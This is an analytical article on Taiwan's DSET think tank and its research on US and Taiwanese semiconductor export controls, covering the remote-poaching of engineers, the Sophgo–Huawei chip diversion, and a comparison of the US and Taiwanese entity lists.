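# Taiwan's DSET on US–China technology competition and export controls

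## DSET and the export controls it studies

The Research Institute for Democracy, Society and Emerging Technology (DSET) is a think tank in Taipei. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), the government body responsible for science policy and research grants, launched it in October 2023. DSET's economic security programme studies how chips, chipmaking equipment, engineers and know-how reach China despite American and Taiwanese restrictions. Most of those restrictions are export controls, which require a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad.

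Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep China from obtaining the advanced chips used to train and run AI systems. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, so a gap in its rules, or a Taiwanese supplier that does not vet its customers carefully, can undo an American restriction. Much of DSET's work is finding such gaps and proposing ways to close them.

### A think tank with a government sponsor

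The plan for DSET came out of a task force that Taiwan's science minister commissioned in 2022 to write a White Paper on science and technology. According to the journal article *How Can Science and Technology Policy Study Contribute to Better Democracy*, the task force picked seven fields, including semiconductors and AI, and stressed their links with geopolitics and national security. One of its main conclusions was that Taiwan needed policy research on those links. The NSTC opened the institute on 2 October 2023, and Focus Taiwan's *National-level research institute on democracy, technology launched* (2023) described it as the country's first national-level institute of its kind.

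A research grant funded DSET's first year. National Taiwan Ocean University's *Research Center for Technology, Democracy and Society( I )*, an entry in a grants database, lists NT$48.781 million (roughly US$1.5 million) for July 2023 to June 2024, all from the NSTC. A centre at National Chengchi University in Taipei hosted the project, which has the same Chinese name as DSET. According to the abstract, the project aimed to create a national think tank and would produce dozens of policy papers for the government to consult. On this evidence, DSET began as a publicly funded project inside a university rather than as a government department. Its present legal form is less clear. DSET calls itself a "national think tank" that the NSTC sponsors, and Taipei Times (2026) placed it "under" the council as late as May 2026, but neither phrase specifies a legal status.

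Jeremy Chih-Cheng Chang, DSET's chief executive, is a lawyer with a doctorate from Kyoto University. According to SEMICON Europa's speaker biography, *Jeremy Chang*, he worked on sensitive technology controls at Japan's science and technology agency, joined DSET in late 2023 to head its economic security group, and took over the institute in September 2024. Min-yen Chiang is deputy director of the economic security group, according to China Observers' *Min-Yen Chiang*. His background is as much in advocacy as in research. Global Taiwan Institute's *Min-yen Chiang* lists a second fellowship, at the Taiwan Economic Democracy Union, where he works on Chinese economic coercion, and a long involvement in Hong Kong's democracy movement.

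The government tie matters more for DSET's advice than for its facts, because anyone can check who owns a company or which names are on an official list, while advice depends on what the adviser counts as a harm. DSET's mission statement names the spread of digital authoritarianism as the danger Taiwan faces. Chang argued at DSET's 2024 forum that preventing technology leaks is essential to Taiwan's standing as a trustworthy partner, as Wu reported in *How is Taiwan holding strong in the global chip race?* Such an institute can be expected to look hard for leaks and to favour closing them, and perhaps to look less hard at what closing them would cost Taiwanese exporters. The Ministry of Economic Affairs, not the NSTC, runs Taiwan's export controls, so when DSET criticises those controls it is criticising a different part of the government from the one it is tied to. Its recommendations are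 proposals to the government, not official policy.

DSET's outside links are mostly with Washington. In October 2026 it signed a memorandum of understanding with C4ADS, a US non-profit research group that traces illicit and state-linked networks. Shereikis (2026), in *C4ADS Announces New Partnership*, mentions planned joint research but no particular project. For its supply-chain summit in June 2026, DSET announced four former US National Security Council officials as speakers, along with companies such as Anthropic and several American think tanks. These contacts give DSET readers among the people who write US policy. They also mean that when DSET and a Washington institute agree, they have not always reached their conclusions independently. For example, Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington wrote the fullest survey of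 Taiwan's export rules in English, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*. They cite DSET's work and thank Chang for comments on their drafts.

### How an American rule reaches a Taiwanese factory

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is a foundry, which means it makes chips that other firms design. CSIS puts its share of the world's advanced chips at over 90 per cent. (DSET, following the research firm TrendForce, counts a chip as advanced if it is made with a process of 16/14 nanometres or below.) TSMC's customers once included the leading Chinese firms as well as Nvidia, and in 2019 it made the first generation of Huawei's Ascend AI chip. Like every advanced foundry, TSMC depends on American machines and design software, which gives Washington leverage over it.

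A Taiwanese foundry that makes AI processors for a Chinese design company may need an American licence to ship them to Shenzhen, even if they never pass through the United States. This depends on what the chips are, who will receive them, and whether US law applies to them.

The product test comes from the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) maintains. In October 2022 BIS added categories for high-performance chips and the equipment to make them. Exporters need a licence to send China processors that meet the performance thresholds. For years BIS reviewed licence applications with a presumption of denial, so the requirement worked as a ban. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy for part of the market by moving Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips to case-by-case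 review.

Foundries have a particular difficulty here because the customer designs the chip and may not be candid about its purpose. The Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025 therefore presumes that an advanced logic chip from a designer without US approval is a controlled AI chip, unless the foundry can rebut this. In November 2026, BIS reduced the ways to rebut the presumption, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

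The second test concerns the buyer. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies, people and institutions whose activities it judges contrary to US national security or foreign policy, and an exporter needs a licence to supply them even with goods it could freely sell to others. Lawyers call this an end-user control. Huawei is on the list, as are the memory maker YMTC and the equipment maker Naura. The weakness is that the control applies to buyers by name, so an unlisted company can order the goods and pass them on, as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, reportedly did with TSMC-made chips that reached Huawei.

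These two tests are enough for chips made in the United States. Chips made in Taiwan must also fall under US jurisdiction, which they can do through the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR). Under the FDPR, US controls can extend to a foreign-made item if it is the direct product of US technology or software, or if it is made with equipment that is itself such a product. Advanced chips from Taiwan meet that description. The rule has several versions with different conditions. One covers advanced chips bound for China, and others apply to companies that have a special mark on the Entity List, such as Huawei. If a company is listed without that mark, a Taiwanese-made chip sold to it may still be outside US jurisdiction if the chip is not of a controlled type.

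The batch for Shenzhen therefore needs a licence if the processors are powerful enough, whoever the buyer is, or if Huawei is a party to the sale, even if the processors are modest. Modest chips for an unlisted buyer do not need a licence.

Complying with the controls has cost Taiwan little so far. Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan’s Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* points out that TSMC replaced its lost Chinese orders because demand for its capacity exceeded supply. It also notes that Taiwanese chip exports to China grew in the years after the first controls, perhaps because Chinese buyers were stockpiling. This is some reason to doubt that tighter rules must hurt Taiwanese industry, though it is weaker evidence about smaller firms, which lack TSMC's excess demand.

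The American rules took their present shape in stages, most of which answered a way around the stage before:

- 2020: The first Trump administration applied the FDPR to Huawei. TSMC halted its business with the company. Huawei had to leave whole product lines for a time, and its revenue fell 23 per cent between 2019 and 2021.
- October 2022: BIS restricted high-end AI chips for every buyer in China. Earlier rules had blocked only customers with open military ties, and shell companies bought on the military's behalf. BIS also began to require licences for goods that would go into advanced chip production in China, and for American citizens and companies that support such production. Nvidia responded with slightly slower chips for the Chinese market, and a year later BIS widened the product categories to catch those too.
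- December 2024: BIS added 140 companies to the Entity List and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors need. It also extended the FDPR to foreign chipmaking tools that contain any US-origin chip. Because "US-origin" here includes chips that came off American machines, Allen and Goldston conclude that practically every chip on earth qualifies.
- November 2026: A licence requirement took effect for advanced chips in overseas data centres that supply "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the existing limits on physical shipment.

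The last of these stops Chinese firms from renting time on advanced chips that someone else owns. BIS already required a licence to sell such chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world, but renting was still allowed. That requirement dates from 2023, and BIS restated it in May 2026, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. Citing the risk of diversion, the November rule also imposes new licence requirements on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but not to Taiwan.

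### Taiwan's own instruments

The batch for Shenzhen must also satisfy Taiwanese law. Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act sets up a licensing system for what Taiwan calls Strategic High-Tech Commodities (SHTC). The International Trade Administration, part of the Ministry of Economic Affairs, runs the system.

Taiwan's main product list derives indirectly from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among 42 states on exports of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Taiwan is not a member and takes its list from the European Union's, which combines the Wassenaar list with those of three other international regimes. The list is slow to change because Wassenaar members, including Russia, add items by consensus, usually once a year. A new item can take up to three years to add. The arrangement's founding document also rules out controls that target a particular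 country.

Taiwan has supplemented the list with some measures of its own. It treats China as a "restricted region", but only for twelve categories of equipment for making semiconductor wafers, so the restriction does not cover the processors in the Shenzhen batch. In June 2026 Taiwan still did not treat the unauthorised export of AI chips to China as a crime, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story in the Taipei Times. A shipment could therefore break American law and leave Taiwanese prosecutors without an obvious charge.

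Taiwan restricts buyers through the SHTC Entity List, its counterpart to the American Entity List. Taiwan's International Trade Administration decides which people and companies go on it. Allen and Goldston judged in 2025 that no US ally had publicly used such a list against Chinese AI and chip firms as Washington had, but Taiwan's additions later that year made that judgement out of date. Taiwan's remaining export control is a catch-all for goods that might end up in weapons of mass destruction. Taiwan has no equivalent of the American rule on services, under which a US citizen may need a licence to provide help even when no controlled goods are transferred.

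Taiwan also lacked a meaningful equivalent of the FDPR, as did every other ally in the CSIS survey. Without one, companies can avoid a control by moving production abroad. In 2019, Japan began to require individual licences for exports of certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese producers moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, which the rule did not cover. Companies in Taiwan could respond the same way to a control that covers only exports from the island. Chuang (2026), in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment*, reported in November that the Ministry of Economic Affairs plans to align its rules with the FDPR under the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, the 2026 US–Taiwan trade deal.

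Export controls apply to goods, so governments screen investment separately. Taiwan has screened outbound investment in the chip industry since 2002, when the ministry issued guidelines limiting what Taiwanese firms may invest in Chinese foundries and in chip design, packaging and testing there. The American programme for screening outbound investment took effect only in January 2025. Taiwan's law on cross-strait relations also requires Chinese investors to obtain permission before investing in a Taiwanese business. The requirement extends to a company in a third country if Chinese investors own more than 30 per cent of it or control it, so enforcement depends on knowing who owns or controls a foreign shareholder.

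People are the hardest to regulate. In 2022, Taiwan amended its laws to create a list of national core technologies, including manufacturing processes of 14 nanometres and below, and to strengthen protection for the related trade secrets. Employees who work on these technologies must now pass a review before they travel to China. The review does not cover engineers who work for Chinese companies without leaving Taiwan, the subject of one of DSET's first investigations.

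DSET uses three kinds of evidence to look for gaps in these controls. It investigates companies by tracing their owners, staff and suppliers, which can show that a particular route into China exists and how it works, but a handful of cases cannot show how common the route is. It also compares official lists to find how many firms, and which ones, Washington restricts but Taipei does not. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) reports one such comparison, along with its recommendation that Taiwan review the older American entries and not adopt every one automatically. A firm's absence from Taiwan's list does not prove that it received any goods. Market analysis, which DSET applies above all to China's growing output of older "mature" chips, can show the size and direction of a change. But a rise in Chinese capacity has many possible causes, and industry-wide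 figures seldom show how much of the rise is due to leaks from Taiwan.

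## Investigations of companies, engineers and suppliers

Chinese chip companies can hire Taiwanese engineers without moving them to China. Min-yen Chiang calls this "remote poaching" in his report *The Remote Poaching Model*, which DSET published in August 2024. According to SecDev's *Export Controls Evasion*, the report came out of a year-long investigation supported by the Open Technology Fund, an American organisation that backs work against online censorship. Chiang summarised his argument a month later in an article for The Diplomat, *Unveiling the Remote-Poaching Model*.

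The practice exists because China's best foundry, SMIC, is behind TSMC. According to Chiang, SMIC could not make chips finer than 7 nanometres in 2024, so a Chinese designer that wanted a more advanced process had to go to TSMC. The designer must then adapt the chip to TSMC's process by checking ready-made circuit blocks, running trial batches and finally moving to full production. After that, it cannot quickly move the design to another foundry. Engineers who already know how to work with TSMC are therefore valuable. In remote poaching, a Taiwanese team designs the chip, manages its production at TSMC and oversees packaging and testing, while the Chinese side provides the money.

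### The Bitmain case

Chiang's main example is Bitmain, a Beijing company that began with chips for mining cryptocurrency. It later moved into "edge" AI chips, which run AI models inside cameras and other devices rather than in data centres.

Bitmain gained access to Taiwanese engineers in two ways. It hired them directly through IC Link, a subsidiary in Hsinchu that recruited so aggressively that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek issued warnings about it. It also spun off a company called Beijing Jingshi in 2019, for which Bitmain supplied the capital and Taiwanese engineers contributed technology in return for shares. The venture later attracted other Chinese investors, including Xiaomi. A second subsidiary in Taiwan, WiseCore Technology, secured production capacity at TSMC and managed manufacturing for Bitmain.

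Neither of Taiwan's investment reviews stopped Bitmain, and Chiang gives a different reason for each:

- **Inbound:** Bitmain sent no money to Taiwan through formal investment channels. Most of the funds for its AI chips stayed in China, where Beijing Jingshi raised them, so Taiwanese officials had no application to review.
- **Outbound:** The engineers set up a company in Hong Kong, and that company took the shares in Beijing Jingshi. Its capital was the minimum needed to register a company there, far below the sum at which Taiwan reviews an investment. What the engineers really invested was know-how, which a threshold in dollars does not measure.

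These failures call for different remedies. Chinese companies already need permission to do business in Taiwan, and Bitmain evaded that rule, so the remedy in the inbound case is to look for companies that never apply. In the outbound case, even diligent officials who screened by the amount of capital would have had no reason to notice the Hong Kong company.

Criminal investigators searched both of Bitmain's subsidiaries in March 2021 and interviewed 19 people, on suspicion that the company had illegally recruited hundreds of engineers over three years (Taipei Times, 2021). According to Chen, Tsai and Madjar in *MAC to stiffen rules on talent poaching*, prosecutors lacked the evidence to charge anyone under the Trade Secrets Act. Prosecutors deferred prosecution and fined four suspects NT$300,000 (about US$10,700) each for doing business without permission.

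That outcome matters for Chiang's larger claim that Taiwanese teams made Chinese chip designers more capable and that stopping these teams slows China's progress in AI. The claim is plausible, since engineers can teach colleagues a great deal without giving away a trade secret. But investigators with the power to search offices could not prove that anyone had passed on trade secrets. The company records Chiang relies on are even weaker evidence that knowledge was transferred, because they show only who owned and financed a business.

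Bitmain was also a known case before DSET existed. Chiang's master's thesis in sociology, *從台商西進到中資東進* (2022), had already derived the remote poaching model from it. The thesis compared three chip designers and found three ways for Chinese firms to obtain Taiwanese foundry technology: remote poaching, orders placed with TSMC by a Taiwanese design company for Chinese customers, and the purchase of a Taiwanese company's technology with Chinese state capital. DSET's report therefore developed an existing idea, and its main case came from a police raid, not from a survey of Chinese-linked designers. Chiang wrote in 2024 that the authorities had uncovered dozens of similar cases in three years, so Bitmain is unlikely to be an isolated case, though these too are only the cases that investigators found.

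### Sophgo and the Huawei chips

Two months after DSET's report, a Bitmain affiliate became the centre of the most serious known breach of the American chip controls. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that analyses chips, reported on an Ascend 910B processor that it had found on a Huawei AI card. A chip inside the processor matched one that the Chinese designer Sophgo had ordered from TSMC, according to The Standard's *US plans to blacklist company that ordered TSMC chip*. TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo and told the US government that its chips might have reached Huawei. In a chapter of Chen and Swanström's *Taiwan in the Hidden War* (2026), Chiang cites reports that Huawei obtained more than two million dies this way. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.)

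Micree Zhan, a co-founder of Bitmain, founded Sophgo in 2019 and held about 22 per cent of it. The Wire China's *Bitmain's Trump Card* reports that Zhan's brother-in-law, a senior Bitmain executive, held supervisory posts at Sophgo subsidiaries, and that the two companies leased adjacent floors of a Beijing office building. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and Bitmain denied any part in the matter, Asia Times reported. The matching chip is strong evidence that Sophgo's order ended up in Huawei's processor, but it does not show who passed the dies on or who at Sophgo knew. The United States added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

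Chiang argues that TSMC could legally supply Sophgo because Sophgo was not on the list at the time. But the product controls and the special rules on Huawei can apply even if the direct buyer is not listed. Whether the sales were lawful therefore depends on how powerful the dies were and on Huawei's part in the transaction. Sophgo's absence from the list explains only why a simple name check did not flag it.

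Chiang's chapter also says that DSET warned of such covert networks in August 2024. Culpium's *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab*, published in January 2025, credits DSET's August report with showing the connection between Bitmain, Sophgo and Huawei.

Chiang's article in The Diplomat, written before the discovery, does not support this. It does not mention Sophgo, and it mentions Huawei only as a customer that TSMC had dropped in 2020. Chiang wrote that Bitmain's orders for high-performance chips were not subject to US export controls, but he worried that lawful orders might still be advancing Chinese chip design. If he had suspected that a Bitmain affiliate was buying for Huawei, he would very probably have said so. SecDev also quotes the report's question of how violations could have occurred despite TSMC's apparent compliance. That question fits the period after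 October 2024, so DSET seems to have revised the text, and later readers may have assumed that the original contained what was learned afterward.

Chiang had described the channel through which Bitmain and its affiliates reached TSMC, but had not foreseen that it would supply Huawei. The description was still useful, because it would have shown anyone checking Sophgo's orders that the company's affiliates had hidden their operations in Taiwan before. Public hints of a link to Huawei were much weaker. One Chinese news site reported that Sophgo's first legal representative had once worked at Huawei, but so have a great many people in Chinese technology.

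SecDev also reports Chiang's finding that Sophgo supplies AI tools for moderating online content, which are already used in Beijing and five Chinese provinces. Chiang connects these tools with state censorship. DSET's mission is to oppose digital authoritarianism, so this gives it a reason to object to such sales even when no chip reaches Huawei.

### Shenzhen's chip plants and their Taiwanese suppliers

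In December 2024 Chiang and Tsai-yi Wang, another DSET analyst, published the next investigation, a study of how the city of Shenzhen was building a chip supply chain around Huawei. Focus Taiwan's *Lesser-known startups could evade scrutiny in China chip sanctions* (2024) summarises their findings. A state-owned investor, Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, fully controls the chip companies PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu. PXW's executives have ties to Huawei. Chiang and Wang warn that such little-known firms can avoid the attention that Huawei attracts and so find it easier to work with Taiwanese companies.

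In October 2023, Bloomberg had named the Taiwanese companies working at these three plants. The Control Yuan, the branch of Taiwan's government that investigates official failings, then opened an inquiry. Its March 2025 report describes the companies' work and gives their replies.

| Taiwanese company | Work in Shenzhen | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| L&K Engineering | Building work at PXW and Pengxinxu, through a Chinese subsidiary | The subsidiary did only interiors, wiring and pipes, and handled no controlled products |
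| Topco Scientific | Waste-water treatment at PXW | It won the contract in early 2022, before the US listed PXW, and supplied no chipmaking materials or equipment |
| United Integrated Services | Interior works at SwaySure | It never signed a contract with Huawei and follows Taiwanese law |
| Cica-Huntek Chemical Technology | Chemical supply systems at PXW and Pengxinxu | It supplied no chipmaking equipment |

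DSET did not discover the suppliers, although Chiang, in a 2026 chapter, counts their involvement among the study's most striking findings. DSET added an account of the suppliers' customer, explaining who owned the plants and why. According to the study, Shenzhen wants to become China's third centre of advanced chipmaking, after Beijing and Shanghai, and Chinese cities compete with one another even as the central government calls for national self-sufficiency. Anyone who follows only the central government's plans would therefore miss part of the effort. Ownership can be hard to establish from outside. The Financial Times identified one chip plant as Huawei's, while sources told DIGITIMES that it probably belonged to a different company.

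DSET also looked at how L&K finances its Chinese business. L&K is listed in Taiwan and its subsidiary is listed in Shanghai, a structure DSET calls "T+A". The subsidiary can raise money from Chinese investors and act more independently of its parent. Wang warned that such subsidiaries could move beyond the reach of foreign regulators. The structure also complicates Taiwan's screening of outbound investment, because a subsidiary that raises money in China can expand without new investment from Taiwan.

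The Control Yuan provided the companies' account and a review of Taiwanese law. It concluded that the rules protecting sensitive technology are scattered across many statutes and that the government needs to investigate and enforce more systematically. It withheld one of its three findings from publication and sent it to the Ministry of Economic Affairs with a request for improvements. The report also notes that Topco's chairman at the time of the Bloomberg story became economics minister in May 2024, which put him in charge of the ministry that screens outbound investment.

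Neither DSET nor the Control Yuan, in its published findings, accuses the four companies of breaking the law. Chiang told Focus Taiwan that he regarded L&K's case as a warning because the company had violated no rules. The evidence also does not show how much the suppliers mattered. A chip plant cannot run without clean air, chemicals and waste treatment, but Bloomberg's list of suppliers to PXW included the French company Air Liquide, so PXW was not relying on Taiwanese suppliers alone.

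### Official poaching cases

Taiwan's investigators have opened far more cases than DSET has studied. Their targets in the spring of 2025 included SMIC, according to TrendForce's *China's Tech Bypass Chip Sanctions* (2025), which describes Chinese firms setting up disguised companies in Taiwan to recruit top engineers. Chang and Hsiao's *Chinese companies investigated for illegal poaching of Taiwanese tech talent* reported that by August 2025 the Investigation Bureau of the Ministry of Justice was looking into 16 Chinese companies. In March 2026 the broadcaster TaiwanPlus reported an investigation of 11 companies, which prosecutors said had used shell companies and higher pay to draw engineers away from Taiwan's science parks.

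The figures support DSET's view that Bitmain was not an isolated case, but they count suspects, and the groups may overlap. They also cover more than chips, since one of the 11 is Anker Innovations, best known for phone chargers. The typical case, like IC Link, is a Chinese business with an undeclared presence in Taiwan. Engineers who work through their own offshore companies leave less evidence for investigators, so the official figures may undercount them.

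Penalties in earlier cases were small. Tsai and Chung, in *Four convicted over tech-talent poaching for China*, report that a Hsinchu court ordered four people to pay NT$450,000 to the state. The sums involved can be much larger. In 2021, in the same week as the Bitmain fines, Hsinchu prosecutors charged five people over TWin Advanced Technology, which they said had received more than NT$558 million from a Shenzhen electronics firm. The Ministry of Economic Affairs had screened and approved the investment, but the defendants had allegedly disguised the money as coming from a non-Chinese foreign investor. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, which handles policy towards China, said at the time that it would seek heavier penalties.

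### DSET's advice and what it would cost

Chiang's main recommendations from these cases are for Taiwanese companies to vet their customers more thoroughly, for the government and companies to share warnings about risky buyers, and for controls to cover the suppliers that outbound screening misses.

The argument for better vetting is that public records showed Sophgo's ties to Bitmain. But Chiang also writes that TSMC flagged Sophgo for possible links to Huawei. If he means TSMC's October 2024 report to Washington, TSMC did so after the dies had shipped, and an earlier check might have helped. If TSMC suspected Sophgo sooner, it lacked a reason to act, and more research into customers would not have given it one.

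Strict vetting can also penalise companies for their ties to other companies. In January 2025 Culpium reported that TSMC was about to make chips in Arizona for Bitdeer, a cryptocurrency company that split off from Bitmain. Chiang said that Bitdeer's ties to Bitmain raised "significant red flags", but accepted that it was unclear whether Bitdeer had broken any rule. Culpium found no clear connection between Bitdeer and Huawei, and Bitdeer's head, another Bitmain founder, had left Bitmain partly because he opposed its move into AI. It is reasonable to question such a customer more closely, but refusing to serve it would require better evidence than its ties to Bitmain.

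Sharing warnings has the strongest support in the record. Investigators raided Bitmain's subsidiaries in 2021, and three years later TSMC was still making chips for a Bitmain affiliate. Knowledge of the case was split between the state, which knew about the hidden offices, and TSMC, which knew about the orders. Chiang proposes a standing arrangement for the government to alert companies to high-risk customers. An expert who advised the Control Yuan also suggested that officials compare the register of Chinese-invested businesses with the case files of prosecutors and the Investigation Bureau. Sharing warnings would cost far less than a new licensing system, though companies would need some way to challenge a mistaken warning.

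Chiang wrote in a 2026 chapter that Taiwan's outbound investment screening restrains the big foundries but does not cover many of the firms around them. That gap is a reason to screen more firms, but in September 2024 Chiang and Muggah wrote that the four suppliers accused of helping Huawei had previously received approval for outbound investment. If so, screening more suppliers would achieve little unless officials also asked whom a Chinese subsidiary would serve and could check again after approval.

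Another of the Control Yuan's experts said that two earlier attempts to pass a law on sensitive technology failed because the drafts were too sweeping and companies objected. The expert said that firms that depend on the Chinese market fear for their sales, while firms that compete with Chinese technology want more protection. Engineers also have an interest, because Chinese employers attract them with higher pay, and removing those employers relieves Taiwanese companies of some pressure to match it. The cleanroom and chemical suppliers risk losing work to foreign or Chinese competitors who would build the same plant.

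## Comparing the Taiwanese and US lists of restricted companies

In *Alignment and Challenge*, which DSET released on 28 August 2026, Tsai-yi Wang compared the US Entity List with Taiwan's SHTC Entity List.

### The overlap

Focus Taiwan reported that 1,490 entities were on both lists at the end of 2025. Wang's percentages measure the share of the American list that Taiwan has also adopted.

| Year of the US listing | Share also on Taiwan's list |
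|---|---|
| 2018–2025 | 55.36% |
| 2022 | 60.79% |
| 2023–2025 | 79.7% |

The share is above average from 2022 onwards, so it must be below average for 2018 to 2021. Measured the same way, Japan's list overlaps with the American one by only about 7 per cent. This low overlap does not necessarily mean that Japan is lax, because a government can also restrict trade by product.

Wang also counted 1,204 entities that both governments added after 2018, 82 per cent of which are Chinese or Russian. Many make computers and electronics or provide scientific and technical services, and Wang connects them with China's military modernisation.

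If the 1,204 shared additions are the 55.36 per cent, then BIS added about 2,175 entities in the period, and about 971 of them are missing from Taiwan's list. This rough estimate combines two published figures and would be somewhat off if they cover different years, since "after 2018" could mean from 2019.

The measured overlap also depends on how one matches names and which list one starts from. The same company can appear under different spellings or aliases, so strict matching would understate the overlap and loose matching would overstate it. Taiwan's list had more than 11,480 entries after the additions of June 2025, according to *Taiwan SHTC Entity List Explained*, a column from the Japanese technology vendor TIMEWELL. On that count, only about 13 per cent of Taiwan's entries are also on the American Entity List. The others include the Taliban and al-Qaeda, as the Taipei Times noted.

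### Fujian Jinhua and the case for a selective review

Wang's example of a gap is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker. BIS listed it in 2018, but Taiwan had not as of August 2026. Wang cites reports that the company could serve as an "underground fab", a plant that makes chips for Huawei out of public view.

Fujian Jinhua is not on Taiwan's list, so a Taiwanese company can sell it ordinary air filters for its cleanroom without violating Taiwan's end-user rules. If Taiwan listed Fujian Jinhua, the same sale would need government approval. Listing makes less difference for sensitive goods, because Taiwan already requires a licence to sell certain wafer-making equipment to any buyer in China.

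Wang recommends that Taiwan's International Trade Administration compare the two lists, focus on US entries from before 2022, and add the firms that matter to Taiwan's economic security. She advises against adding every name missing from Taiwan's list. This restraint is sensible because the US list reflects Washington's judgement of its own security and foreign policy, and each added name requires Taiwanese companies to seek permission for sales that may be harmless.

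The review would not need a new statute. Wang points out that the trade administration extensively revised its list in June 2025 without a change in the law.

Her test for inclusion is harder to defend. She told Focus Taiwan that the administration should decide which missing entities are "so prominent" that they belong on the list. Yet DSET's own study of Shenzhen warned about firms that few people had heard of, and Sophgo, not Huawei, ordered the chips from TSMC. Exporters are probably already wary of well-known companies. A review of older entries would also leave more recent gaps, since about one in five of the entities that BIS listed from 2023 to 2025 is missing too.

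### Trade, enforcement and influence

The 80 per cent overlap counts each entity once, whether it is Huawei or a small trading company, so Taiwan may block more or less than 80 per cent of the trade that Washington wants to stop. Only customs or company records could show what the firms missing from Taiwan's list bought from Taiwan.

A listing also has to be enforced. After the June 2025 additions, Taiwanese officials said customs would not release unlicensed shipments to listed buyers (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). But officers who check names can stop these shipments only if the paperwork identifies the real buyer.

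The figures are even weaker evidence of whether Washington steers Taipei. Wang links the rise in 2022 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to Taiwan's growing importance in global supply chains. Two governments that oppose the invasion may well list the same Russian arms suppliers without either following the other. The percentages also appear to group entities by the year BIS listed them. If so, they do not show when Taiwan listed the same entities, and Taiwan may have added them later in a few large batches.

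Evidence outside the lists points more strongly to American influence. According to Bloomberg's story in the Taipei Times, Washington told Taipei for years that Huawei was helping the Chinese military before Taiwan came to the same conclusion in June 2025. About a month before it listed Huawei, Taiwan told BIS that it planned to strengthen its controls on chip technology. Wang also mentions the export control officer who took up a post in 2024 at the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy. Taiwan may also have had a domestic reason for the listings. Bloomberg Law's *Taiwan Aims to Ensure Its Security With Tech Export Controls* (2025) reports that Taiwan's vice president, Hsiao Bi-khim, said their purpose was to keep Taiwanese technology from compromising Taiwan's own security.

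### What Taiwan has changed since June 2025

Taiwan has tightened its rules in several steps:

- June 2025: The trade administration added 601 entities to its list, by TIMEWELL's count, including Huawei, SMIC and several of their subsidiaries. It did not announce the change at first, and the names came to light in an updated list on its website.
- February 2026: Taiwan extended its product list. The ministry's draft of November 2025 had covered quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, according to BusinessWorld's *Taiwan to further tighten export controls for dual-use technology* (2025). TIMEWELL dates the change to 11 February and notes that even open orders then needed a licence.
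- June 2026: The ministry added another 145 entities, according to Global Trade Alert's *Chinese Taipei* (2026). Wang's figures stop at the end of 2025 and so do not include them.

None of these steps allowed prosecutors to charge people directly with smuggling AI chips. Taiwan's first known detentions of suspected AI chip smugglers, in May 2026, were on charges of falsifying documents.

A larger case followed in August, when prosecutors in the port city of Keelung charged nine people in connection with 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Those charged included an Nvidia employee and two employees of the server maker Super Micro. According to a summary of the allegations by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, the defendants claimed that the servers were for a rented facility in Taiwan, but the facility lacked the rack space, power and bandwidth to run them.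 Prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "core figure" and alleged that the manager had assured colleagues the site had passed inspection. Some shipments went through Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong. Customs officers intercepted 56 servers, and the other 74 reached buyers in China.

A longer list of Chinese companies would probably not have stopped this sale, because the declared user was in Taiwan. As in the Sophgo case, the seller's paperwork named a customer that the lists did not restrict. An honest inspection of the building would have been more useful than checking its operator's name against the lists.

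Taiwan now plans to restrict exports by product as well as by buyer. In October Bloomberg reported that the government would add AI servers and the latest chips to its list of controlled goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. Smugglers would face up to five years in prison under the Foreign Trade Act, a fine of around US$92,500, or both. The main benefit would be a simpler charge, because prosecutors could base a case on the unlicensed export itself without proving that someone had falsified a document. Sentences would not necessarily be longer, since prosecutors in the Keelung case had already asked for five years for four of the defendants.

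Chuang reported in November that Taiwan plans to align its rules with the FDPR. This could mean making it an offence in Taiwan to ship goods that American law already restricts, which would be enough to achieve the stated purpose of keeping Taiwan from becoming a transshipment route. Or it could mean, more ambitiously, claiming authority over goods that factories abroad make with Taiwanese technology, as Washington does with American technology. Only this broader rule would deal with companies that avoid Taiwanese controls by moving production overseas.

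Neither plan was in force in early December 2026. On 6 December the ministry said it was still studying wider controls on advanced chips and discussing them with companies (Stan, 2026, *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*). For now it relies partly on persuasion, and in 2026 it held 18 sessions to remind businesses of Taiwanese and foreign export rules.

### How closely to follow Washington

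Taiwan's economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, attributes the planned controls to commitments in the ART, which Taiwan and the US signed in February 2026. In return for lower US tariffs, Taiwan accepted terms that include aligning export controls. The agreement needed approval from Taiwan's legislature, and Taiwan also has to turn the export-control commitments into domestic rules before its prosecutors can use them.

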